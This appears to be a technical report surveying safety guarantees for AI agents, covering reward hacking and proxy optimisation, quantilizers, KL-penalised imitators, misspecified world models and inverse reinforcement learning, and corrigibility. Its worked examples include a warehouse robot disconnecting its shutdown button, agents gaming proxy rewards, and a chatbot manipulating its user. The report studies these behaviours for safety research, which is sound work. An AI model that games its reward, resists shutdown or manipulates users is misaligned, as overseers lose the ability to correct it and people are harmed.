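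One remedy is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. All gains in a suitably chosen proxy are then real, but designers would need a way to protect attributes they may not have thought of. The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it always counts the attributes on which a unit of resources currently does the most good. In the recommendation example, the original proxy is right until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the designers have to change it.

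Revising the proxy guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. Without the condition on waste, the robot might wreck an attribute the proxy omits for a negligible gain, and switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. People must also remain able to change the robot's objective, so this guarantee assumes the kind of corrigibility that the earlier guarantees were meant to secure.

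### Unhackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that are safe however an optimizer uses them. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Improving an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because any set of rooms it prefers to another is worth at least as much under the true reward.

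The two-room proxy is safe only because of a tie. It gives a score of 1 both to cleaning the attic alone and to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. If the designers learn a reward of 0.99 for the bedroom instead of 1, the proxy scores the attic alone higher, even though that is worth half as much under the true reward. Unhackability is therefore what this report calls a knife-edge guarantee, because a small error in the reward can break it.

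The guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. A 50 percent chance of cleaning the attic scores 0.5 on the two-room proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0 but has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for every environment with finitely many states and actions. If an agent can adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

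A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the true reward weight these frequencies differently, and neither is trivial, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still leave room for small changes.

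If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a proxy that is unhackable, not trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues find it by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal.

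Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts a pair of policies even when their true values differ by only a millionth. They suggested counting only pairs whose true values differ by more than some ε, which makes the guarantee approximation-robust. If every policy's proxy value is within h of its true value, a policy with a higher proxy value can be worse than the alternative by at most 2h, so no pair counts when ε is 2h. But h must be at least as large as the worst error, which in the lift-shaft example was a thousand times the average.

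### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage without knowing how large the errors are or where they occur. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the choices a human would make. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of them. The robot that chose among its top 100 actions was a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

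No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of choosing from the top 1 percent, where the expected harm is at most 100 times that of following the trusted distribution.

Suppose a human operator makes a disastrous choice once in a million decisions. A robot with q = 0.01 makes it at most once in 10,000. If the disaster does a million units of harm, the expected harm per decision is 1 for the human and at most 100 for the robot. The robot reaches that maximum when the proxy ranks every disastrous choice in the top 1 percent, and it never makes one if the proxy ranks them all lower.

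Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems and tests their limits. Let k be the expected loss that the proxy overlooks when an agent simply follows the trusted distribution. If the proxy never underrates an action, then

$$\text{true value} \ge \text{proxy value} - \frac{k}{q}$$

For the robot with 1,000 actions, k is 0.012. With q = 0.1 the bound is 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84, which equals the true value in the table. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee of this kind. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely, all the overlooked harm might be in that action.

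The condition about underrating matters because overlooked benefits can cancel out overlooked harms in the average. Suppose the proxy misses 10 units of good in half of a human's choices and 10 units of harm in the other half. The average loss k is then zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half and lose 10 every time. If the proxy can underrate actions by up to c, the guarantee gets worse by c(1 − q)/q, which is 10 here.

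Carey shows that if overlooked harms have an upper limit but overlooked benefits don't, either pure optimization or pure imitation has the best guarantee. If neither has an upper limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Quantilizers also do badly over many decisions. A disaster with a one in 10,000 chance per decision has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in 10,000 decisions, compared with 1 percent for the human. The problem is worse for harms that take a sequence of actions. If the robot makes 20 choices in a row, each from the better half of what a human might do, a particular sequence can become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. A sequence that a human would follow once in a million attempts could become almost certain.

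Designers can avoid this multiplication by ranking whole plans instead of single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with human demonstrations. In one, a car has to drive out of a valley, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forwards. The third is a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Ordinary optimizers exploited the proxy in all three games and had lower true scores than the quantilizers.

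A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The top 1 percent of pinball's 380 demonstrations is about four games, which may be too few to learn from. The theorem also covers only exact sampling from the top fraction, and these quantilizers were networks that had learned to copy it.

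### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers often have a policy that already works acceptably and want to know whether optimizing a proxy would improve on it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to such a base policy. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, so a reasonable proxy can still be very wrong about things the base policy never does. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns.

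Laidlaw and colleagues simulated traffic in which some of the cars are autonomous and the true goal is short commutes for everyone. Average speed is a good proxy for that goal as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers optimized average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move faster.

Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures how far a policy departs from the base policy. It is the average, over everything the new policy does, of how many times more likely each action in each situation has become, minus one. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

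$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

A quantilizer's χ² is at most 1/q − 1, so the bound is easy to try out. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9.

| Fraction q | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards follow a joint normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
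| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

With q = 0.1, the policy is certain to improve on the base policy. With q = 0.01, it probably improves by much more, but the bound no longer excludes a large loss. Unlike Taylor's guarantee, this one allows the proxy to be wrong in both directions. It weakens smoothly as the correlation falls, so it is approximation-robust. At a correlation of 0.5, the bound doesn't guarantee improvement at any of these three fractions.

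The correlation r is hard to measure. Over all 1,000 of the warehouse robot's actions, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.52 with the true value, but without the lift shaft it would be 1. If the designers check 100 actions at random, there is a 90 percent chance that they will miss the lift shaft and measure a perfect correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for leaving the base policy in several simulations. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward left out the political downsides of restrictions. In the glucose simulation, where a controller gave insulin to diabetic patients, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. They also trained a language model against a small learned reward and used a larger one as the "true" reward. Higher numbers are better.

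| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

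All four proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing any of them without a penalty led to much worse results than the base policy. The table shows the penalties at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers normally can't observe the true reward, so results in practice would probably be worse.

The usual penalty compares only the actions that the two policies would take in the same situation. The glucose controller could keep that penalty small by giving slightly less insulin each time, but after many small reductions, the patients' glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the situations the two policies reach prevents this. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for AI agents that act over many steps.

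### How thick the error's tail is

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgments of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The standard safeguard is to subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence resembles χ², but it averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, so it grows much more slowly when a rare output becomes common. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, χ² is 99, while the KL divergence is only 4.6.

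*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this safeguard can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. The paper writes the proxy as the true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. Normally distributed errors, for example, are light-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

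It does so by very rarely producing enormously overrated outputs. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base model. A policy can raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise match the base model.

| Errors above | New frequency | KL divergence | Average error gained | Most it could gain if errors were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 | 0.20 |
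| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.024 |

The last column is for a standard deviation of 1. As the divergence shrinks towards zero, the policy keeps its gain of 15 if the errors are heavy-tailed, but the possible gain shrinks too if they are normal.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the optimization achieves nothing. The policy behaves almost exactly like the base model, so true utility, if it is light-tailed, stays near the base model's level while the proxy becomes very high. This is a much milder failure than the lift shaft. They add that such policies are only one way to get a high reward, and that what happens in practice depends on the training.

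If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the true utility as high as you like. Large errors of this kind waste most of the optimization but don't cause it to lower the true utility. For example, if both are normal and the error has twice the standard deviation of the true utility, one fifth of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility.

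Independence is essential to this result, and an unbiased proxy isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about outputs whose true utility is above 1 or below −1, and it has normal errors with an average of zero for everything in between. An output with a very high score is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a lucky error. Selecting for ever higher scores brings the true utility to 1 and no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs the best need the least luck.)

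Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous.

They also searched directly for strings that the larger reward model overrated, because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot and gain only about 0.02 in reward. With the same divergence, the policy could instead choose the best of about 600,000 ordinary chatbot answers. The search found no sign of the catastrophic case, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

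Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this may introduce a new error. For example, an agent that trades stocks for a capped profit has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing a language model against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower its score on a better reward model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. The same thing happened when they generated many answers and kept the one the imperfect model scored highest. This decline shouldn't have occurred if the imperfect model's errors had been light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, so that the features a reward model overrates tend to make answers worse.

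Later work has found the same pattern with other training methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Developers can slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback, but each round helps less than the one before.

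The survey also covers reward models that write out their reasoning before they give a score. They consistently beat score-only models on fixed test examples, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when researchers train a language model against the reward models. A developer who chose between two reward models by test accuracy could therefore pick the one that leads to the worse language model.

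## Guarantees when the agent's model of the world is wrong

The proxies above mismeasured how good an outcome was. An agent can also mispredict the outcomes of its actions, and many guarantees for learning agents rely on an assumption to handle this. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a prior weight, and moves weight towards those that predict its observations best. The usual proofs assume realizability, meaning that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true.

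If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, a standard result bounds the agent's total expected prediction error over all time, measured in KL divergence, by ln(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, the bound is 13.8, which is very little for an agent that makes millions of predictions. The bound is infinite if the weight is zero.

### How data can make a wrong agent more certain

Suppose the warehouse robot knows everything about its patched shutdown button except the chance that someone presses it on the first day, which is 20 percent. Its designers gave it only two hypotheses, 10 percent and 25 percent, with equal weight. As before, it disconnects the button if it estimates the chance at more than about 21.1 percent. It then reads records of other robots' first days, and exactly 20 percent of them include a press.

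| Records read | Weight on 25 percent | Estimated chance of a press | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17.5% | leaves the button alone |
| 10 | 59% | 18.9% | leaves the button alone |
| 100 | 97.7% | 24.7% | disconnects it |
| 1,000 | almost exactly 100% | 25.0% | disconnects it |

The robot starts out safe and becomes unsafe once it has studied the evidence. Its estimate starts 2.5 percentage points too low and ends 5 points too high, by which time it is almost certain. It comes to favor the 25 percent hypothesis because that predicts the records better than the 10 percent hypothesis does, but 25 percent still isn't accurate enough for a margin of 0.1.

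Adding a third hypothesis of 20 percent would correct the robot's behavior even with a prior weight of one in a million, although the robot would need about 2,050 records. The added hypothesis wouldn't have to be exactly right, since the robot would also settle on one of 20.5 percent and leave the button alone. The robot therefore doesn't need exact realizability, but some hypothesis has to be close enough to the truth for the margin at stake.

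Designers of a real agent can't easily check this. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that no list an agent could compute with will contain an exact description of the world, because the world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe the same difficulty for two players who learn each other's strategies in a game. Each assumes that the other's strategy is on a certain list. But a strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, so at least one player may face a strategy they never considered. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and they have solved it only in special cases.

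Learning theorists often respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about how the world works and ensure only that the learner does about as well as the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that these guarantees are hard to get when a learner has to both predict and act. In reinforcement learning, they usually require an impractical amount of data.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

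Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. It relies on a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. One standard model has people always choose optimally. In another, called Boltzmann rationality, they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. In a third, maximal causal entropy, they maximize their reward plus a bonus for randomness. Real people fit none of these models exactly.

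Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about people are harmless if the learner has unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Mistake | What the learner still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | wrong β | the ranking of all policies |
| Boltzmann rationality | people choose in some other random way, but their best action is always the likeliest | the optimal policies |
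| Maximal causal entropy | wrong weight on randomness | the ranking of all policies |
| Optimal choice | any | nothing guaranteed |
| All three | wrong discount factor, or wrong model of what actions do | nothing guaranteed |

The tolerance in the second row allows almost any pattern of occasional mistakes, but it doesn't cover habits. If a supervisor usually takes the longer route through the warehouse out of habit, the robot will conclude that they like it.

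The last row is more worrying, because designers tend to pick the discount factor rather arbitrarily. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor need not lead to nearly the right policies, as Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies alike, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. No standard behavioural model guarantees a distance below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor or in the model of what actions do.

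Their explanation uses an environment with a direct route and a detour, which the numbers below illustrate. Suppose a supervisor can walk straight to the loading dock, worth 1 to them, or go through a storeroom, worth 0. The supervisor's discount factor is 0.89 per step, but the robot assumes it is 0.9. Under that assumption, the supervisor's choices fit this simple reward and fit equally well one that also gives a bonus of 900 for entering the storeroom and a penalty of 1,000 one step later, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If the robot learns the second reward and someone then corrects its discount factor to 0.89, the detour becomes worth 900 − 890 = 10, and the robot always takes it. If the true discount factor were 0.8999, a bonus and penalty a hundred times as large would have the same effect.

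If the robot had kept planning with 0.9, its error would have cancelled out, much as it did when Holtman's agent computed its own compensation. But designers often want to use a learned reward in a new environment, where none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies, even with no mistake about the person.

A wrong model of what actions do can reverse a reward completely. In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves on a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for every move to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight move and 2 for a diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite amounts for moves to the left. Nobody could tell these rewards apart by watching someone on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the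 first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

Even with the right model, a slight error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If β is 1 and a person values one option 0.01 more than another, they choose it 50.25 percent of the time. A robot that measures 49.75 percent will infer the opposite preference. The distance measure overstates this problem because it ignores how strong a preference is, and here the person barely prefers one option to the other.

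The theorems also describe the worst case. A learner that favors small, simple rewards would never infer the 900 and the −1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, but the true reward must then be among those that remain, which is the realizability assumption again. In practice, the error in the inferred reward may change more gradually. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

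### Imitators as a safety anchor

If inferring people's goals is delicate, designers might prefer to keep an agent close to what people do. The KL penalty in language-model training does roughly this, because the original model learned to predict human text. Laidlaw's guarantee for such penalties assumed that the base policy was acceptable. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), the base policy is a learned imitator of someone trustworthy, and the penalty may not keep the agent close to how that person would act.

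KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator ensures that it gives a reasonable probability to everything the person does, but not that it gives zero probability to what the person would never do. Suppose an operator never pushes parcels down the lift shaft, but the imitator gives this a chance of one in 1,000. The operator's divergence from the imitator is then only 0.001. An agent that always uses the lift shaft has a divergence of 6.9 from the imitator and an infinite one from the operator. A quantilizer has the same problem if its trusted distribution is learned.

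The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses are all computable ways of behaving, with more weight on those that need shorter programs. Let U be the agent's imperfect utility function and E an event that has never happened before. Once E happens, the agent can come as close as it likes to the highest possible expected utility with a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of at most

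$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d$$

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. The third term covers a number the agent needs for its search, which is its target value v times the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. d is a constant.

The proof starts from any hypothesis about the person and adds the clause "after E, switch to maximizing U." If the clause takes 40 bits, the new hypothesis has at least 2^−40 of the old one's weight. Data from before E cannot favor the old hypothesis over the new one, because the two differ only after E. An agent that makes the switch therefore adds at most 40 bits of divergence, however long it goes on maximizing U.

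More training data helps only because the simplest unprecedented event still to come becomes more complex to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The imitator's hypotheses include a person with computable behaviour, so realizability is not the weak point. The agent exploits the imitator's justified uncertainty about what that person would do in a new situation. There is still some hope, because the theorem applies to an imitator nobody can build and shows only that a high-utility policy exists within the budget. It does not show that training would find this policy, and the policy is dangerous only if near-maximal utility requires something bad.

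Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to another model. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent's divergence from it could be at most 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

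With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns, Mixtral gave more silence a high probability, so the agent used most of its budget early and needed little to continue. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. Any way of talking that always stays within 10 nats must have a probability of at least one in 22,000 under Mixtral, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers behave like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teaching better in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89 percent with the 20-nat agent.

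When the team made the conversations longer without raising the total divergence budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. Developers who monitor the average divergence per token would have seen it fall. The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, which is the central step of the proof. It doesn't show that high-reward policies are simple in general, and silence is a mild failure.

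### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

One repair is to have the agent act on the worst of the hypotheses it finds plausible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent keeps its highest-weighted world models until they cover a fraction β of the total weight (unrelated to the β in Boltzmann rationality). It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. It lets a mentor choose the action when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and sometimes when the mentor might earn much more reward.

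The guarantee covers any event E that has never happened and is not too complex to recognize, even if the designers never thought of it. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model μ. The agent's list of models also contains a variant of μ in which all rewards stop forever once E happens, and c_E is the weight of that variant relative to μ. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so the evidence can't rule out the variant. If β is high enough to keep the variant among the plausible models, causing E is worth nothing in the worst case, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

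The bound shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, but it is useful only if the agent is extremely pessimistic. If the true model has a weight of 1 percent and c_E is one in a million, β = 0.95 gives a bound of five million. A bound of 1 percent requires β = 0.9999999999. Having the mentor choose the actions for a long initial period could raise the true model's weight to nearly 1, but would leave c_E unchanged.

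The true world still has to be on the list, since the bound is infinite if w(μ) is zero. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the list contains every computable world. But running such an agent takes more computation than running any of its models, so a world that contains another such agent may not be on the list. The results about performance also require the mentor's policy to be on a separate list.

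Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero, but they don't prove how long either takes. The agent can even outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to favor the better one. But the theorem applies to beneficial novelty as well as harmful novelty, so a sufficiently pessimistic warehouse robot would avoid a better way of stacking parcels until the mentor had shown it. They also mention an experiment by Gaskett in which always assuming the worst did more harm than good.

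Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to imitators. A pessimistic imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person it imitates assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives the operator a 70 percent chance of sorting, 30 percent of waiting and zero of using the lift shaft, while another gives 50, 40 and 10 percent. The imitator then sorts 50 percent of the time, waits 30 percent, never uses the lift shaft, and asks for help the remaining 20 percent.

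If the true model of the person remains among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The true model remains plausible with probability 1 − δ if the plausibility cutoff is below δ times that model's prior weight. For example, if δ and the prior weight are both 1 percent, the cutoff must be below one in 10,000.

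This approach gives up autonomy. The sum of the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking a question is finite over all time, but that would still allow 2,000 questions in the first million steps and more after that. An agent that has to stay close to human behaviour may also miss much of what a superhuman planner could do. Nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several trained models together, but are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

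### Sets of probabilities in place of one

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions (a credal set) rather than a single distribution that gives everything an exact probability. One such hypothesis is that the chance of a press is between 15 and 25 percent and may change from day to day. The agent doesn't weight the possibilities in the set, and it judges each policy by the worst of them. Realizability then requires only that one of the agent's partial descriptions of the world is true.

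Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies this to problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms. In each round, the agent picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis h* allows for that arm, and the agent sees the outcome. Kosoy and Pathak define regret over T rounds as

$$R_T = T V^* - E[\text{total reward}], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_P[\text{reward}]$$

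The agent's regret is thus measured against someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. Kosoy had shown that regret can grow as slowly as √T for a large class of such problems, but not that the computation was feasible. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case with linear rewards and constraints. It achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. They also showed that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for those is unlikely.

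The guarantee compares the agent only with the worst case, so a vague hypothesis makes it easy to meet. The hypothesis that anything might happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing better than the worst possible outcome. A narrower hypothesis gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to exclude the real world, so designers have to trade truth against usefulness. The guarantee also applies only when each round starts afresh. Cohen and Hutter note that no regret bound is possible in general environments, where a single mistake can be permanent.

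Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for very simple problems. In one problem, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and never switches even if the first arm has been giving higher rewards. If the environment is not adversarial, the agent could average up to 0.3 less per round than it would by picking the first arm.

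In another test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned some probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent assigned none.

| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
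| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Picking the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 each time, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means it picked that arm 99 times. It avoided disaster by giving up nearly all the benefit of the better arm. The test also provides little evidence about agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world, since even the badly calibrated Bayesian agent included the true world among its hypotheses but gave it too little weight.

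The worst case for the agent's reward need not be the worst case for people. Suppose the warehouse robot correctly assumes that the chance of a press is between 15 and 25 percent. In the worst case, leaving the button alone is worth 7.75, while disconnecting it is always worth 8.1, so the robot disconnects it. An ordinary robot that assumed 20 percent would have left it alone. The operators could raise the penalty for disconnecting from 0.9 to more than 1.25, which would make leaving the button alone worth more even at the least favorable probability in the range.

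## Whether a nearly corrigible agent is safe enough and stays that way

Even if designers choose their penalties and world models well, their agent will probably still disobey in rare cases. It may ignore one shutdown order in a thousand, or obey in every situation except one that nobody tested. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a lapse does and whether lapses become rarer or more common as the agent learns, modifies itself or builds successors.

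### Control with probability one

Carey and Everitt set the strictest standard. They wanted people to stay in control even if those people changed their minds, and borrowed a test for this from Alex Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if letting it run leaves people at least as well off as shutting it down would, even when their values and behaviour change. According to Theorem 14, an agent passes this test for every change of mind that doesn't make people less vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance, both with probability one.

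An agent that shuts down at the right times can still harm its user. Suppose a chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. The chatbot shuts down exactly when it should, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down immediately.

Carey and Everitt show that nothing weaker is enough by taking an agent with some lapse and constructing a person it harms. Suppose the warehouse robot would ignore one shutdown order in a million in some situation. Imagine operators who always order a shutdown in that situation and who lose α whenever the robot disobeys. They expect to lose α/1,000,000 each time the situation comes up. The value of a shutdown doesn't depend on α, so for a large enough α they would have been better off switching the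 robot off at the start. A similar construction works for lapses in vigilance.

A lapse in corrigibility may go unnoticed. A robot might have obeyed every order its operators have given so far, but would ignore any order given while it was loading a truck. Its record would be perfect until they first had a reason to stop it during loading.

Theorem 14 is therefore a knife-edge result, because the proof chooses α after the lapse is fixed. Carey and Everitt accept that requiring vigilance with probability one is strict, and they leave the question of when existing methods come close enough to future work. They also propose an algorithm that maximizes reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could simply build an agent to maximize it.

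### What a small lapse costs

The argument for "any lapse is too much" fails if there is a limit to the harm. Let e be the probability that people need a shutdown and don't get one, whether because they failed to ask or because the agent failed to obey. Let M be the most they can lose, compared with a shutdown, when that happens. In every other case, either the agent shuts down or letting it run is at least as good. So

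$$E[U] \ge E[U_{\text{shutdown}}] - eM$$

This is a bounded-loss guarantee, and halving e halves the maximum loss. Suppose the robot's work is worth 1 unit a day, it can do at most 500 units of harm before someone cuts the power, and e is 0.001 per day. The operators then lose at most 0.5 units a day from lapses, so the robot is still worth having.

If the robot could start a fire that did a million units of harm, the bound would be 1,000 units a day, which doesn't help operators decide whether to use the robot. A bound of 1 would require an e of one in a million. To be 95 percent confident of that from tests alone, the operators would need about three million shutdown drills without a lapse. If the robot needed stopping on only one day in 100 and ignored orders at random, 30,000 drills would be enough. But lapses may not be random, since an agent has most reason to resist when its plans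 conflict most with what people want.

The bound is vacuous if M has no known upper limit. An agent that escapes control once may prevent every later correction, and M then includes everything it will ever do. People can reduce e by ordering a shutdown whenever they are in doubt. This still counts as vigilance, but they lose useful work each time the doubt was unfounded.

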